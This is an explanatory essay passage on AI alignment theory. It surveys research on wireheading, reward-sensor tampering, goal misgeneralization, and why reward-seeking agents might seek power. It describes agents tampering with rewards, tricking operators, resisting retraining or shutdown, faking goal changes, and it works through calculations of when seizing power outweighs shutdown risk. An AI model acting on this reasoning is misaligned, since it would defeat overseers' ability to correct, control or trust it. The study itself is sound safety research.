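When Yampolskiy wrote his survey, most researchers who had considered the question thought that an agent able to foresee the effects of changing itself would choose not to wirehead. He regarded the problem as unsolved. His only examples of wireheading by machines came from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko searched for interesting discoveries and could change its own rules and goals.

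Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight, and often found in the morning that it had shut itself down. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and then found that it could avoid errors by doing nothing. On another occasion, a rule arose that looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules credited with proposing them. It got a very high rating because it seemed partly responsible for everything that went well.

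Lenat's solution was to keep the code for the reward function apart from the code that Eurisko could change. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems but not for superintelligent ones, which might break through the protection or get somebody else to do it for them. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would protect it indefinitely, so they look for agents with no incentive to tamper with it.

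Eurisko didn't understand what it was doing, so it is weak evidence about agents that can foresee the consequences of their actions. Yampolskiy mainly doubts that those agents' foresight would be perfect. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the drive to preserve goals with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Yampolskiy replies that in real life nobody would know exactly what the pill did. Even an agent that was right about 99 per cent of changes to itself would make an unsafe change one time in a hundred. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, he concludes that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on.

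The last step goes too far, because very few of the agent's trillions of decisions would be about changing itself. An agent that knew it could make mistakes might change itself rarely, or try each change on a copy first. A mistake could also damage its goals in many ways other than wireheading. But the worry doesn't depend on trillions of decisions. An agent that got each change right 99 per cent of the time would have a 37 per cent chance of making a hundred changes without a mistake, and less than a 1 per cent chance of making five hundred. It might also be unable to recover from a mistake, because if it came to want only a high number in its register, it would see nothing to correct.

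Yampolskiy also suspects that an agent that fully understood its own design would realise that its overall "meta-goal" was to fulfil goals in general. It could then swap a hard goal for an easy one. This argument seems circular. The chess robot wants to win at chess, not to fulfil whatever goals it has, and an easier goal would lead to fewer wins. An agent with Yampolskiy's meta-goal would be like the robot that cares about its register, since it would value the feeling of success over any particular success. Some agents may be built like that, but understanding its own design wouldn't give an agent that meta-goal.

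He explains human drug-taking in a similar way. He argues that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so those without a strong commitment have little reason to prefer anything else to wireheading. People devoted to a cause, such as Gandhi and Mother Teresa, are less likely to do it. Two examples don't establish this claim, but it is consistent with the example of the parent, who stays out of the machine only if she cares enough about her children.

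### Learning a goal from a signal

The designers of a chess-playing robot could write its utility function by hand if they knew how the robot represented a won game. Everitt and Hutter point out that this is difficult for a vague goal such as making people happy, and more difficult if the agent is a neural network whose internal states its designers can't interpret. It is much easier to reward the agent whenever someone is satisfied with what it does. But the agent then learns about its goal only through the reward signal, which it may be able to fake.

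Everitt and Hutter tried to combine the two approaches by having the agent treat rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function, which it tries to maximize. The simplest version of this agent still tampers with its reward sensor. Suppose it assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing a chess game being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. Losing has an expected utility of −1/3, so the agent should avoid it. But the agent can lose on purpose and set its sensor to read +1. It would then treat the reading as proof that losing is worth +1, so it expects a utility of +1 from this plan.

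Everitt and Hutter prevent an agent from tampering with its reward sensor by forbidding any action after which the rewards it expects to see would differ from those it thinks it would deserve. For example, an agent that loses and rigs the sensor is certain to see +1, but it thinks there is only a one-third chance that losing deserves +1. The rule therefore excludes this action, and nobody has to list every way to tamper with a sensor. In a simulation with twenty possible states, an ordinary reward agent always picked one in which a faulty sensor read the maximum of 3. Under most settings, an agent following the rule could choose only states with an accurate sensor. However, Everitt and Hutter worked this out only for agents that take one action and receive one reward.

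Their method has another weakness, which affects any attempt to learn a goal from rewards. The agent's candidate utility functions might include "whatever the sensor reports". Everitt and Hutter observe that this function fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not anyone has tampered with the sensor.

Suppose a chess agent starts out 99 per cent sure that its goal is to win games and 1 per cent sure that it is to make the sensor read 1. After a thousand games in which the sensor reports the result correctly, it is no surer of either, because both goals fit all the rewards it has seen. Then it loses a game while the sensor is stuck at 1. If its goal were to win games, the reading should have been −1, so it concludes that its goal must be to make the sensor read 1, which no evidence can count against.

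An agent that allowed for faulty sensors could dismiss some readings, but it would need a way to tell faulty readings from good ones. Everitt and colleagues find the same difficulty with an agent that learns directly what its user intends. Such an agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from its data how the user's feedback relates to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may trust feedback that it has corrupted or ignore a correction that it needs.

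Everitt and Hutter hope that the agent will start out thinking the goal about the sensor so improbable that it never has enough reason to wirehead. For a neural network, the corresponding hope is that training will tend to produce goals about chess rather than sensors, even though both would earn the same rewards. This may well happen, since, as Turner warned, reward can shape a network without becoming its goal. But rewards alone can't confirm that the network has learned a goal about chess. Designers could punish the agent whenever they caught it tampering with the sensor, but an agent that had learned never to tamper would earn the same rewards as one that had learned to avoid tampering only when it might be caught.

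## Why a self-stimulating agent might still seek power

An agent that controlled its own reward signal might seem to have no further use for the world. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* quotes a tweet in which the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made a joke of this idea. His "theorem", named after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, is that a superintelligent AI won't take on any task harder than hacking its own reward. *The Lebowski Theorem* describes how people turn this into an argument against catastrophe. A machine clever enough to kill everyone for the sake of paperclips could more easily bribe somebody to change its code, or alter its own memory with gamma rays, and would then presumably sit still and harm no one.

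A rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain, as in Olds's experiments, is no threat to anybody. It gets the current only as long as the experimenter leaves it on, but it doesn't know that. A machine that understood where its reward came from would also understand how it could lose it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a survey of research on the ideal learner AIXI, guessed that AIXI would probably not take drugs, because they would kill it and so leave it with little reward in the long term.

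### An agent with code to lose

Ring and Orseau's agents could use the delusion box without risk because nothing could harm them. In the second half of their paper, they put the agent's code inside the world, where other things could rewrite it. They then compared the reward agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is the original and 0 otherwise.

They argued that in a simple case, an optimal reward agent behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent. In this case, the only program that can replace the agent's original code is a "simpleton", which does the same thing at every step and makes the box output a reward of 0. While the original code is running, the agent can make the box output 1, and an optimal reward agent always does. Its reward is therefore 1 whenever the code is intact and 0 whenever it isn't, and the survival agent scores each step the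 same way. Because the two agents also look equally far ahead, they rank every plan the same way. For example, a plan that keeps the code intact for 80 of the next 100 steps is worth 80 to both.

This short proof assumes that the agent already knows how its world works and that it fakes only its reward, so it can still watch for danger. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way. But the conclusion depends heavily on the simpleton's reward of 0. If the replacement program also kept the box at 1, the reward agent would have no reason to protect its code.

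In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) defined death as the point after which an agent receives nothing more, and proved that agents like AIXI treat it as a reward of 0 forever. If all other rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death as long as it can expect some reward by living. If all other rewards are negative, it kills itself at the first opportunity. Subtracting 2 from every reward normally wouldn't change what such an agent should do, but here it makes death the best outcome, because the reward for death stays at 0.

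Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a safety device, since an agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough. They admit that a suicidal agent could be dangerous too. If rewards ranged from −1 to 0, an agent that fixed its reward at the maximum would do no better alive than dead, so it would have no reason to defend itself.

Wanting to survive doesn't always mean wanting power. Ring and Orseau mention that an agent might make itself safe by hiding or negotiating as well as by eliminating threats. They also argue that a survival agent would stop exploring in some worlds. If the world deletes the agent's code for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action, the agent will eventually give up that action for good. It then won't find out if the action later becomes harmless, and it could end up withdrawing from the world.

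### The number on the box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue for a more alarming outcome. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and an agent receives the number the camera sees as its reward. We hope the agent will learn to improve the world. But its rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in front of the camera, so it can't tell which one it is supposed to raise. It could find out by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the paper, and from then on the agent would try to control what the camera sees.

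The box is magic so that nobody can blame the result on a badly chosen measure of how good the world is. The argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* goes through in turn:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up explanations of how its world works.
2. It understands what information is worth and what it costs, and acts accordingly.
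3. It isn't heavily biased from the start against the explanation that its reward depends on the camera.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough ways to act can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to the camera, and the last two allow it to take control of the world and keep it.

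Cohen expects the third assumption to fail for some agents. For example, a program that has only seen a chessboard can explain its rewards by its wins at chess, and would need a much more complicated theory to attribute them to a computer on Earth. One objection to the first assumption, which Turner also makes, is that a trained agent may not be trying to get reward at all. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. It can do well only by watching the score to find out what counts as success, and he thinks this amounts to trying to maximise reward.

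That doesn't quite follow, because a score can be evidence about a goal without being the goal. For example, a player who discovers a bug that adds a million points may decide that the score no longer measures how well she is playing. Whether a trained agent would reason the same way depends on what goal it has learned, as with the chess agent whose sensor was stuck at 1.

Cohen also noticed that the list should have included the assumption that a test is possible. An agent that knows it will never see another reward can't run a test, so it would have to give some weight to both explanations. It would try to raise the number on the box while guarding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. People would be much better off with this agent, but it would still want a great deal of power.

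Doubting the first four assumptions means doubting whether an agent would wirehead. Bach's joke assumes it would, and the dispute is over what it would do next. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never stop trying to make its reward more secure. They say more energy could always reduce the risk of asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans damaging the camera, so the agent would compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth.

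In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen argued that an agent that changed its own code to fix its reward at the maximum would also have to take over the world. Otherwise, people would notice that something was wrong and shut it down. He was responding to the interviewer's suggestion that changing a line of code would be easier than taking over the world.

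### What a safer signal is worth

Suppose an agent has fixed its reward at one unit a year, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that it loses the signal for good. If we count the year of the loss as a full one, the expected number of years of reward is

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/0.01 = 100

If the agent can reduce the yearly risk of losing its reward signal from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it can expect 1/0.001, or 1,000, years of reward instead of 100. This tenfold gain comes from raising its chance of keeping the signal through any one year only from 99 to 99.9 per cent. Cutting the risk to 0.01 per cent would give it 10,000 years. Each tenfold cut adds more expected reward than the last, whereas the agent that had made its 32 paperclips gained less from each new check.

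The agent should therefore accept very large risks to become more secure. Suppose trying to gain more power has a probability *q* of getting the agent switched off at once. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − *q*) × 1,000 > 100, which holds for any *q* below 90 per cent.

The argument depends on the agent being able to keep reducing the risk, which isn't one of the six assumptions. If no defence could ever get the risk below 0.1 per cent a year, the agent could never expect more than 1,000 years, and its final precautions would gain it little. Seizing more energy may also be dangerous. Cohen says that an agent already almost certain of its reward would become wary of doing anything new, such as taking its own computer apart. A war against humanity would also be new, so an agent that was already very safe might do better to avoid one.

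### Discounting and short horizons

The agent in this example values a year of reward in the distant future as much as a year of reward now. The table shows what happens if it values later reward less. The last column gives the largest risk of immediate shutdown the agent should accept to cut the yearly risk from 1 to 0.1 per cent.

| How the agent counts future years | Expected reward at 1% risk | Expected reward at 0.1% risk | Largest risk worth taking |
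|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Only the next 100 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 33% |
| Only the next 10 | 9.56 | 9.96 | 4% |
| Each worth 90% of the one before | 9.17 | 9.91 | 7% |
| Each worth half of the one before | 1.980 | 1.998 | 0.9% |

Strong discounting weakens the incentive to seek power but doesn't remove it. The agent in the last row would still seek the extra safety if the risk of doing so were low enough. Discounting also does little to weaken the incentive when the threat is close. If people had a 50 per cent chance of switching that agent off each year, its expected reward would be only 1.33. To bring the annual risk down to 1 per cent, it should accept up to a 33 per cent chance of immediate shutdown.

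A short horizon is stricter, because the agent ignores all rewards after the cut-off. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would take over the world, which would take much longer than an hour. But the agent might be able to break the clock that tells it when the hour is up, so he thinks designers should ask how long that would take. A short horizon removes any reason to seek power that the agent couldn't use before the cut-off, but the agent still has a reason to take whatever power it can get and use in time. A short horizon also makes the test with the sheet of paper less worthwhile, because the test uses up a larger share of the time the agent cares about.

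### Rewards that end with the episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that would have nothing to gain from power over the outside world. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The agent learns from all its past sessions, or *episodes*, but tries to maximize only its reward in the present one. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. The agent's output can affect the outside world only after the door opens, when the rewards for that episode are already settled.

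This design removes the agent's incentive to seek power outside the room, but the agent still has reasons to seek power inside it. It could charm the operator into giving it high rewards. It would also lose out if the operator left before the time limit, so it has a reason to keep the operator there.

The agent must also believe that outside power is useless to it. Suppose it is unsure whether its reward is the number the operator typed or the number the computer's memory will hold later. If the reward is the number in memory, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into altering the memory after the episode. Both theories fit everything the agent has seen as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

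Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent penalise theories that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that tracks events outside the room should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They prove that, if this is right, an agent with a severe enough penalty will probably eventually settle on theories that give it no reason to meddle outside. The proof doesn't cover the agent's early behaviour, and the agent would need far too much computation for anyone to build it.

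### Agents that can have enough

Capping the yearly reward doesn't make an agent passive, since the agent with the 1 per cent risk could never get more than one unit a year and still gained by lowering that risk. The agent would have to want only a limited total. If it wanted a hundred years of reward and nothing after that, its chance of getting them would be 37 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, 90 per cent at 0.1 per cent, and 99 per cent at 0.01 per cent. Each reduction in risk now adds less than the one before, as with the 32 paperclips, so the agent would eventually stop if each reduction had any fixed drawback.

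The incentive to seek power disappears only if the agent also regards some probability of success as good enough. An agent content with a 90 per cent chance has no reason to reduce the risk of failure below 0.1 per cent, but it still has a strong reason to reach 90 per cent. Limited goals therefore make an agent passive only when they are easy to satisfy. Even a satisfied agent isn't averse to power, and might take more if it had another use for it.

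Boredom and diminishing returns can also limit self-stimulation in animals. Tomasik observes that a simple learner without them might keep returning to one source of reward until it died of exhaustion. Boredom would draw it away from that source, as it perhaps did for Olds's rats with electrodes in the forebrain, but a bored agent looks for something else to do.

### Agents that miss the danger

Tomasik also imagines a robot that seeks light and ends up pressed against a light bulb for ever. It won't guard the power station, because it doesn't know that the bulb depends on one. The robot doesn't seek power and is as passive as the Lebowski argument predicts, but it is also far from superintelligent.

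More capable agents can underestimate danger too. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI becomes ever more confident that it won't die, however dangerous its world is. Only its own death could prove it wrong, and it can't learn from that. Suppose an agent starts out thinking its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. After surviving twenty steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous world at only about 11 per cent. An agent that learned about threats only in this way would put less and less effort into protecting its reward. It might still fear dangers it had always avoided, such as stepping off a cliff, because it would have no evidence that it could survive them.

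An agent that sees the danger might not act on it because it is weak and, as Cohen says, people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad. It would still have good reason to want power, and would wait only until it expected to win.

People might hope to stop a self-stimulating agent from seeking power by having other machines guard it. Cohen objects that if the guards also wanted reward, the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. But the guards might have reason to refuse, because the agent would no longer need to keep its promise once it had gained power.

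## How a means comes to be valued for itself

A couple saving for a flat want money only for what it will buy, whereas a miser wants it for itself. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), tried to explain how the first kind of desire can turn into the second. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". But people who repeatedly use money to get what they want come to associate it with satisfaction, and many end up wanting it for its own sake. Mill noticed that the desire to have money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires that money once served fade.

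Mill thought the same happens with power and fame, although these also give some pleasure of their own from the start. Their main attraction, he wrote, is the "immense aid" they give to our other wishes. Power is especially likely to become valued for itself because people use it to get almost anything, so almost any success can strengthen the association. A fondness for corkscrews, by contrast, could grow only out of drinking wine. If Mill was right, the means that are useful for the most goals are also the ones agents would most often come to value for their own sake.

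The results can also be good. Mill believed that people come to love virtue in the same way: they first want it for the pleasure it brings and the pain it prevents, and later want it for itself. He thought that loving virtue made people a blessing to everyone around them, whereas loving money, power or fame often made them harmful.

Mill also held that happiness is the only thing anyone desires as an end, so he had to say that the miser's money had become part of the miser's happiness. The philosopher G. E. Moore called this "contemptible nonsense" in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica*, because Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and money is neither. The objection damages Mill's theory of happiness more than his observation about misers, but it raises the possibility that the miser wants only the pleasure of owning the coins, in which case they are still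 a means. One could test this by asking him whether he would swap the coins for a drug that gave him just as much pleasure.

Habit is another possibility. Mill pointed out that people may go on doing something they no longer want to do, or want to do it only because they always have. A retired baker who still gets up at four in the morning has not necessarily come to value getting up at four.

Something like Mill's process also happened in evolution. Eating and mating helped our ancestors leave descendants, so natural selection favoured animals that wanted food and sex. Most of these animals knew nothing about the connection, and people who do know about it still want sex when they use contraception. But natural selection has no goals and the animals never wanted descendants, so nothing here started with one goal and ended with another. Food was a means only in the sense that its effect on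 reproduction explains why animals want it.

A liking for status or influence may be partly inborn for the same reason, but nobody is born wanting banknotes. *Two notions of a goal* argues that, with a few exceptions such as suckling, people learn which states to aim for from feedback during their lives.

### How value spreads back from a reward

Machine learning has a simple rule by which whatever leads to a reward gains a value of its own. In *temporal-difference learning*, an agent stores a number V(s) for each state *s*, which is its estimate of the discounted reward still to come from there. After every step, it corrects the estimate:

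V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state the agent has moved to, *r* is the reward it received on the way, and γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before the step. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent corrects at once.

Suppose an agent picks up a key, takes one step to a chest and opens it, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the learning rate α be 0.5, and let every value start at zero. On the first try, the step to the chest changes no values, because the value of being at the chest with the key is still zero. Opening the chest then raises that value to 0.5. On the second try, the step to the chest still earns no reward, but it leads to a state worth 0.5, so the value of having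 the key rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225.

| Tries so far | Value of having the key | Value of being at the chest with the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |

The key's value approaches 0.9, the reward of 1 discounted by one step. If the agent first had to fetch a ladder to reach the key, the value of having the ladder would approach 0.81. The agent receives no reward for the key or the ladder, but if it always moves towards the state with the highest stored value, it will pursue both.

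This resembles Mill's association, but the key's value of 0.9 is still only a forecast of the reward from the chest. If someone empties the chests, the key keeps its full value on the first try, because the agent hasn't yet found out. The value then falls to 0.675 on the second try, 0.45 on the third and less than 0.01 on the tenth. The key would count as a final goal only if it kept its value after the agent had learned that it no longer led to anything.

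### Taking the reward away

Psychologists use the *devaluation test* to check what an animal is working for. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats some. When they return the rat to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn anything new about what pressing brings. If it presses less than a rat that still likes the food, it was pressing for the food. If it presses just as much, it isn't pressing because of the food's present value.

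When Olds's experimenter cut the current, the rat gave up after about seven presses. It faced an easier problem than a rat in the devaluation test, because it could discover that the lever had stopped working. In the devaluation test, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately: that the lever brings food, and that the food is no longer worth having.

An agent that relies on stored values would at first keep pursuing the key even if it had learned elsewhere that the contents of chests were now worthless, because its stored value for the key changes only when it walks from the key to a chest again. An agent that plans by working out what the key will lead to would stop pursuing it immediately. An agent that had stopped learning might pursue keys forever. Developers commonly train a neural network and then fix its weights before releasing it, so it could keep pursuing something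 long after the reason for pursuing it is gone.

Even an agent that never stopped might have only a habit, like the baker. It would be more natural to say that the agent wanted keys if it found new routes to them when someone blocked the old ones, and gave up other things to get them.

### Keys and shields

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests like these. The goal was to open chests, and each key opened one chest. The agent picked up any key it came across. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent with five keys and ten chests, for example, could use every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so with ten keys and five chests, half the keys were useless.

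In the test, the agent behaved as though its goal was to collect as many keys as possible, and it only sometimes visited the chests. Langosco and colleagues suggested that it may have learned to pursue keys because it got keys more often than it opened chests, and the two went together in training.

A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), explains why training can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that valued keys as well as chests would collect keys sooner than it should but would still open chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, it would make long detours to get every key it could reach. An agent trained only where keys are scarce therefore earns nearly the same reward whether or not it values keys for themselves.

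In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues found a similar effect with protection, which is closer to power. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected, lost one whenever a monster caught it, and could pick up shields to defend itself. Agents trained only in 25-step games, where monsters were usually still present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. They collected somewhat fewer shields and more apples by then, but the change was smaller than in agents trained in 200-step games, so an agent can apparently come to value a means for itself to a greater or lesser degree.

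These agents were very simple and could not consider what the keys or shields were for. An agent that had never encountered a spare key may also not have learned that keys can be spare, which is closer to ignorance than to valuing keys for themselves. The experiments show that a useful thing can stay attractive to an agent after it stops being useful, but they are weaker evidence that an agent able to understand the change would behave the same way.

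### What reward leaves behind

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) generalises the idea to almost everything a trained agent values. Suppose you go out for pizza. The taste triggers a reward in your brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", and makes you more likely to think and act that way again. But the reward doesn't strengthen any desire for reward unless you were also thinking about your brain's reward system.

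Turner applied this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The button strengthens whatever in the robot led it to notice rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns what the button does and realises it could press the button itself. Turner saw no reason why it would, because its training has made it care about rubbish, and it can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons and leave the rubbish lying around.

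Turner had two replies to the view that training for reward must produce agents that want reward. The first was that some theorems guarantee a learning algorithm will find the behaviour with the most reward, but only if the agent explores thoroughly enough. If people learned like that, he wrote, a big enough reward from cocaine on the other side of the world would eventually send everyone there to take it. Real agents don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself. His second reply was that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce agents that want it. Evolution selected for reproduction without producing animals that want above all to reproduce. Similarly, if an agent is rewarded only for reaching a red object, training selects equally for wanting reward and for wanting red things.

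If Turner's theory is right, wireheading is less likely, but agents could still come to value power. An agent often has to gather information, money or access before it can earn a reward, so training could strengthen its interest in those too. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped produce the essay, remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change what the robot valued. The robot would then be seeking power as a means of protecting goals that had themselves begun as means to reward.

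Turner later added a note that limited the essay to certain methods of training, in which rewards adjust the agent's behaviour directly. Critics have pointed out that some agents instead make plans by searching for whatever they predict will earn the most reward, and it seems fair to say that such agents are aiming at reward. Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent would acquire other values long before it knew what reward was, as children do. But a language model has read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before anyone starts to reward it, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to make it an AI's main goal. (Experiments have since tested this in language models.)

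*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares Turner's view with its rivals. It starts from the premise that training strengthens whatever motives lead to rewarded behaviour, and several kinds of AI could earn high rewards. One wants reward itself. Another wants something else, such as paperclips, and earns reward only so that developers will release it with that goal intact. A third, the kind Turner would expect, has many narrow motives that together produce the rewarded behaviour.

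Varied training might favour an interest in reward. Training an AI to solve mazes and write sonnets will strengthen its maze-solving habits only in mazes, but a wish for reward can help it with both. Turner noticed this himself. However, narrow motives are quick to act on, and they might be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

The essay also describes how the AI that wants paperclips might come to want reward for its own sake. If all it ever needs to do in training is earn reward, its wish for paperclips never affects its behaviour and could fade, leaving only the wish for reward. This is very like what Mill said about money, except that the final goal fades because it is never used. The essay raises this only as a possibility, and an AI that sometimes had to weigh reward against paperclips during training might keep its original goal.

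Training might even produce an AI that values a kind of power for its own sake. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls this an *influence-seeker*, an AI that wants its motives to keep influencing what it does once people are using it. Suppose developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then train the tendency out of it. An influence-seeker would refuse, to avoid being changed. *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary reasoning about means, and that the same considerations support goals such as influence-seeking.

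### Keeping means and ends apart

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when the AI reflects on them. An agent that could think about its own goals might notice that it was pursuing something useless and stop.

Yudkowsky argued in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that means and ends are different kinds of thing, and that a clearly designed agent would never confuse them. Suppose you put your car keys in your pocket to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. You take the keys out again. You have passed the devaluation test without having to learn from wasted trips.

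In the formula for expected utility, only outcomes have utilities. Yudkowsky's example is a woman with pneumonia whose brother is deciding whether to give her penicillin. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death has a utility of 0. She has a 90 per cent chance of living with penicillin and a 30 per cent chance without it, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The penicillin has no utility of its own, so if her brother came to believe that it caused pneumonia, he would immediately have reason to keep it from her.

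Treating a means as valuable can still save effort. Someone who has worked out that getting into the car is useful doesn't need to work it out again every morning. But Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody would get into the car by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. Nor does anyone need to value opening car doors for its own sake in order to get into the car. People stop treating a means as valuable when they see that it no longer serves their goal.

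He conceded that the human brain doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of value. We probably don't remember how we came by most of our values, and working it out is slow and unreliable. A neural network that learned its values from rewards might be in the same position, since nothing in the training described above marks a value as derived from another.

Reflection would help an agent that still had its original goal. If the maze agent still wanted to open chests and saw that it had plenty of keys, it would stop collecting them. But an agent that had come to want keys for their own sake would judge its options by that goal too, and might protect it. A miser who asks himself whether he really wants the money can sincerely answer that he does. Some people abandon a desire once they see where it came from, as when a woman who grew up poor stops hoarding jam jars. She can stop because the jars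 get in the way of her other goals, or because she never wanted them for their own sake.

### Making the common means into ends

Yudkowsky thought it was an error to turn a means into an end, but Roko Mijic proposed doing so on purpose. He began with instrumental convergence. Someone who wanted as many red-haired people as possible would want progress in science and engineering, and so would someone who wanted as many prayers to Zeus as possible. Even an agent that wanted paperclips could use knowledge and creativity. Mijic called such things *universal instrumental values* and suggested that we adopt them as final goals, because they depend less than other goals on who is choosing.

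Yudkowsky replied in 2008 that following the proposal would mean constantly losing sight of one's purposes. Nearly every agent finds the ability to travel useful, for example, so someone who followed it should drive around with no destination. He also thought that Mijic had listed only the means that people find attractive. One reader said that destroying everyone with different goals would also be useful to many agents, but another answered that it would usually not be worth it.

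Most agents would also have no reason to adopt the proposal. A machine that wants paperclips gains nothing by wanting knowledge for its own sake, because it already pursues as much knowledge as will help it make paperclips. Pursuing more would mean making fewer paperclips. Mijic later accepted most of the criticism, including the point that a preference for universal values is only another preference. His proposal is therefore about what people should value, and gives little reason to expect that an intelligent agent would come to value power or knowledge in this way.

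### Rewriting goals to bargain

An agent may do better to adopt a new final goal when others can see what it wants, as Omohundro's vengeful agent did. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) generalized this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*. They expect an agent to rewrite its utility function if the change would serve the old function better. In most cases, the agent must also care how others will treat it, and those others must be able to observe its goals at least partly.

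An agent can gain more by changing its goals than by keeping its old ones and behaving as the new ones would require, because others react to what it will want later as well as to what it does now. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants only paperclips, and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once they were no longer a threat to it. If it visibly changes itself to care about them as much as about paperclips, they may leave it on, and it will make more paperclips than if they had switched it off.

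Bargaining gives a similar reason to change. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing, and they would normally take $50 each. If one rewrites itself so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, and the other can see this, the other does better by accepting $20. But if both rewrite themselves this way, they both get nothing.

How many agents should do it can be worked out from these figures. Let *q* be the share of possible partners that already insist on $80. An agent that joins them can expect 80 × (1 − q) dollars, and an agent that doesn't can expect 50 × (1 − q) + 20 × q. Joining pays as long as

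80(1 − q) > 50(1 − q) + 20q

which holds when *q* is below 60 per cent. Beyond that, an agent does better to stay accommodating. So the agents would settle into a mixture of the two kinds and would not all come to have the same goals.

The changes Miller and colleagues describe would give agents final goals such as keeping promises, taking revenge or never giving in to blackmail. None of these is a desire for power as such. But they also imagine many equally advanced agents competing for scarce resources, where any agent that falls slightly behind will die. Agents that put more weight on influencing the others would get more resources, so each would have to give up almost everything else it cared about. The survivors might all end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to survival. Miller and colleagues stress that this is only a possibility. The agents might agree to limit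 the competition, or different goals might work best in different places. An agent far stronger than all the others would not need to change its goals.

The argument also depends on agents being able to read one another's goals. People can't yet do this reliably with neural networks, and an agent that could convincingly fake a change in its goals would usually prefer that to a real change. Other agents would know this and demand better evidence, which might lead agents to choose goals that are easy to check.

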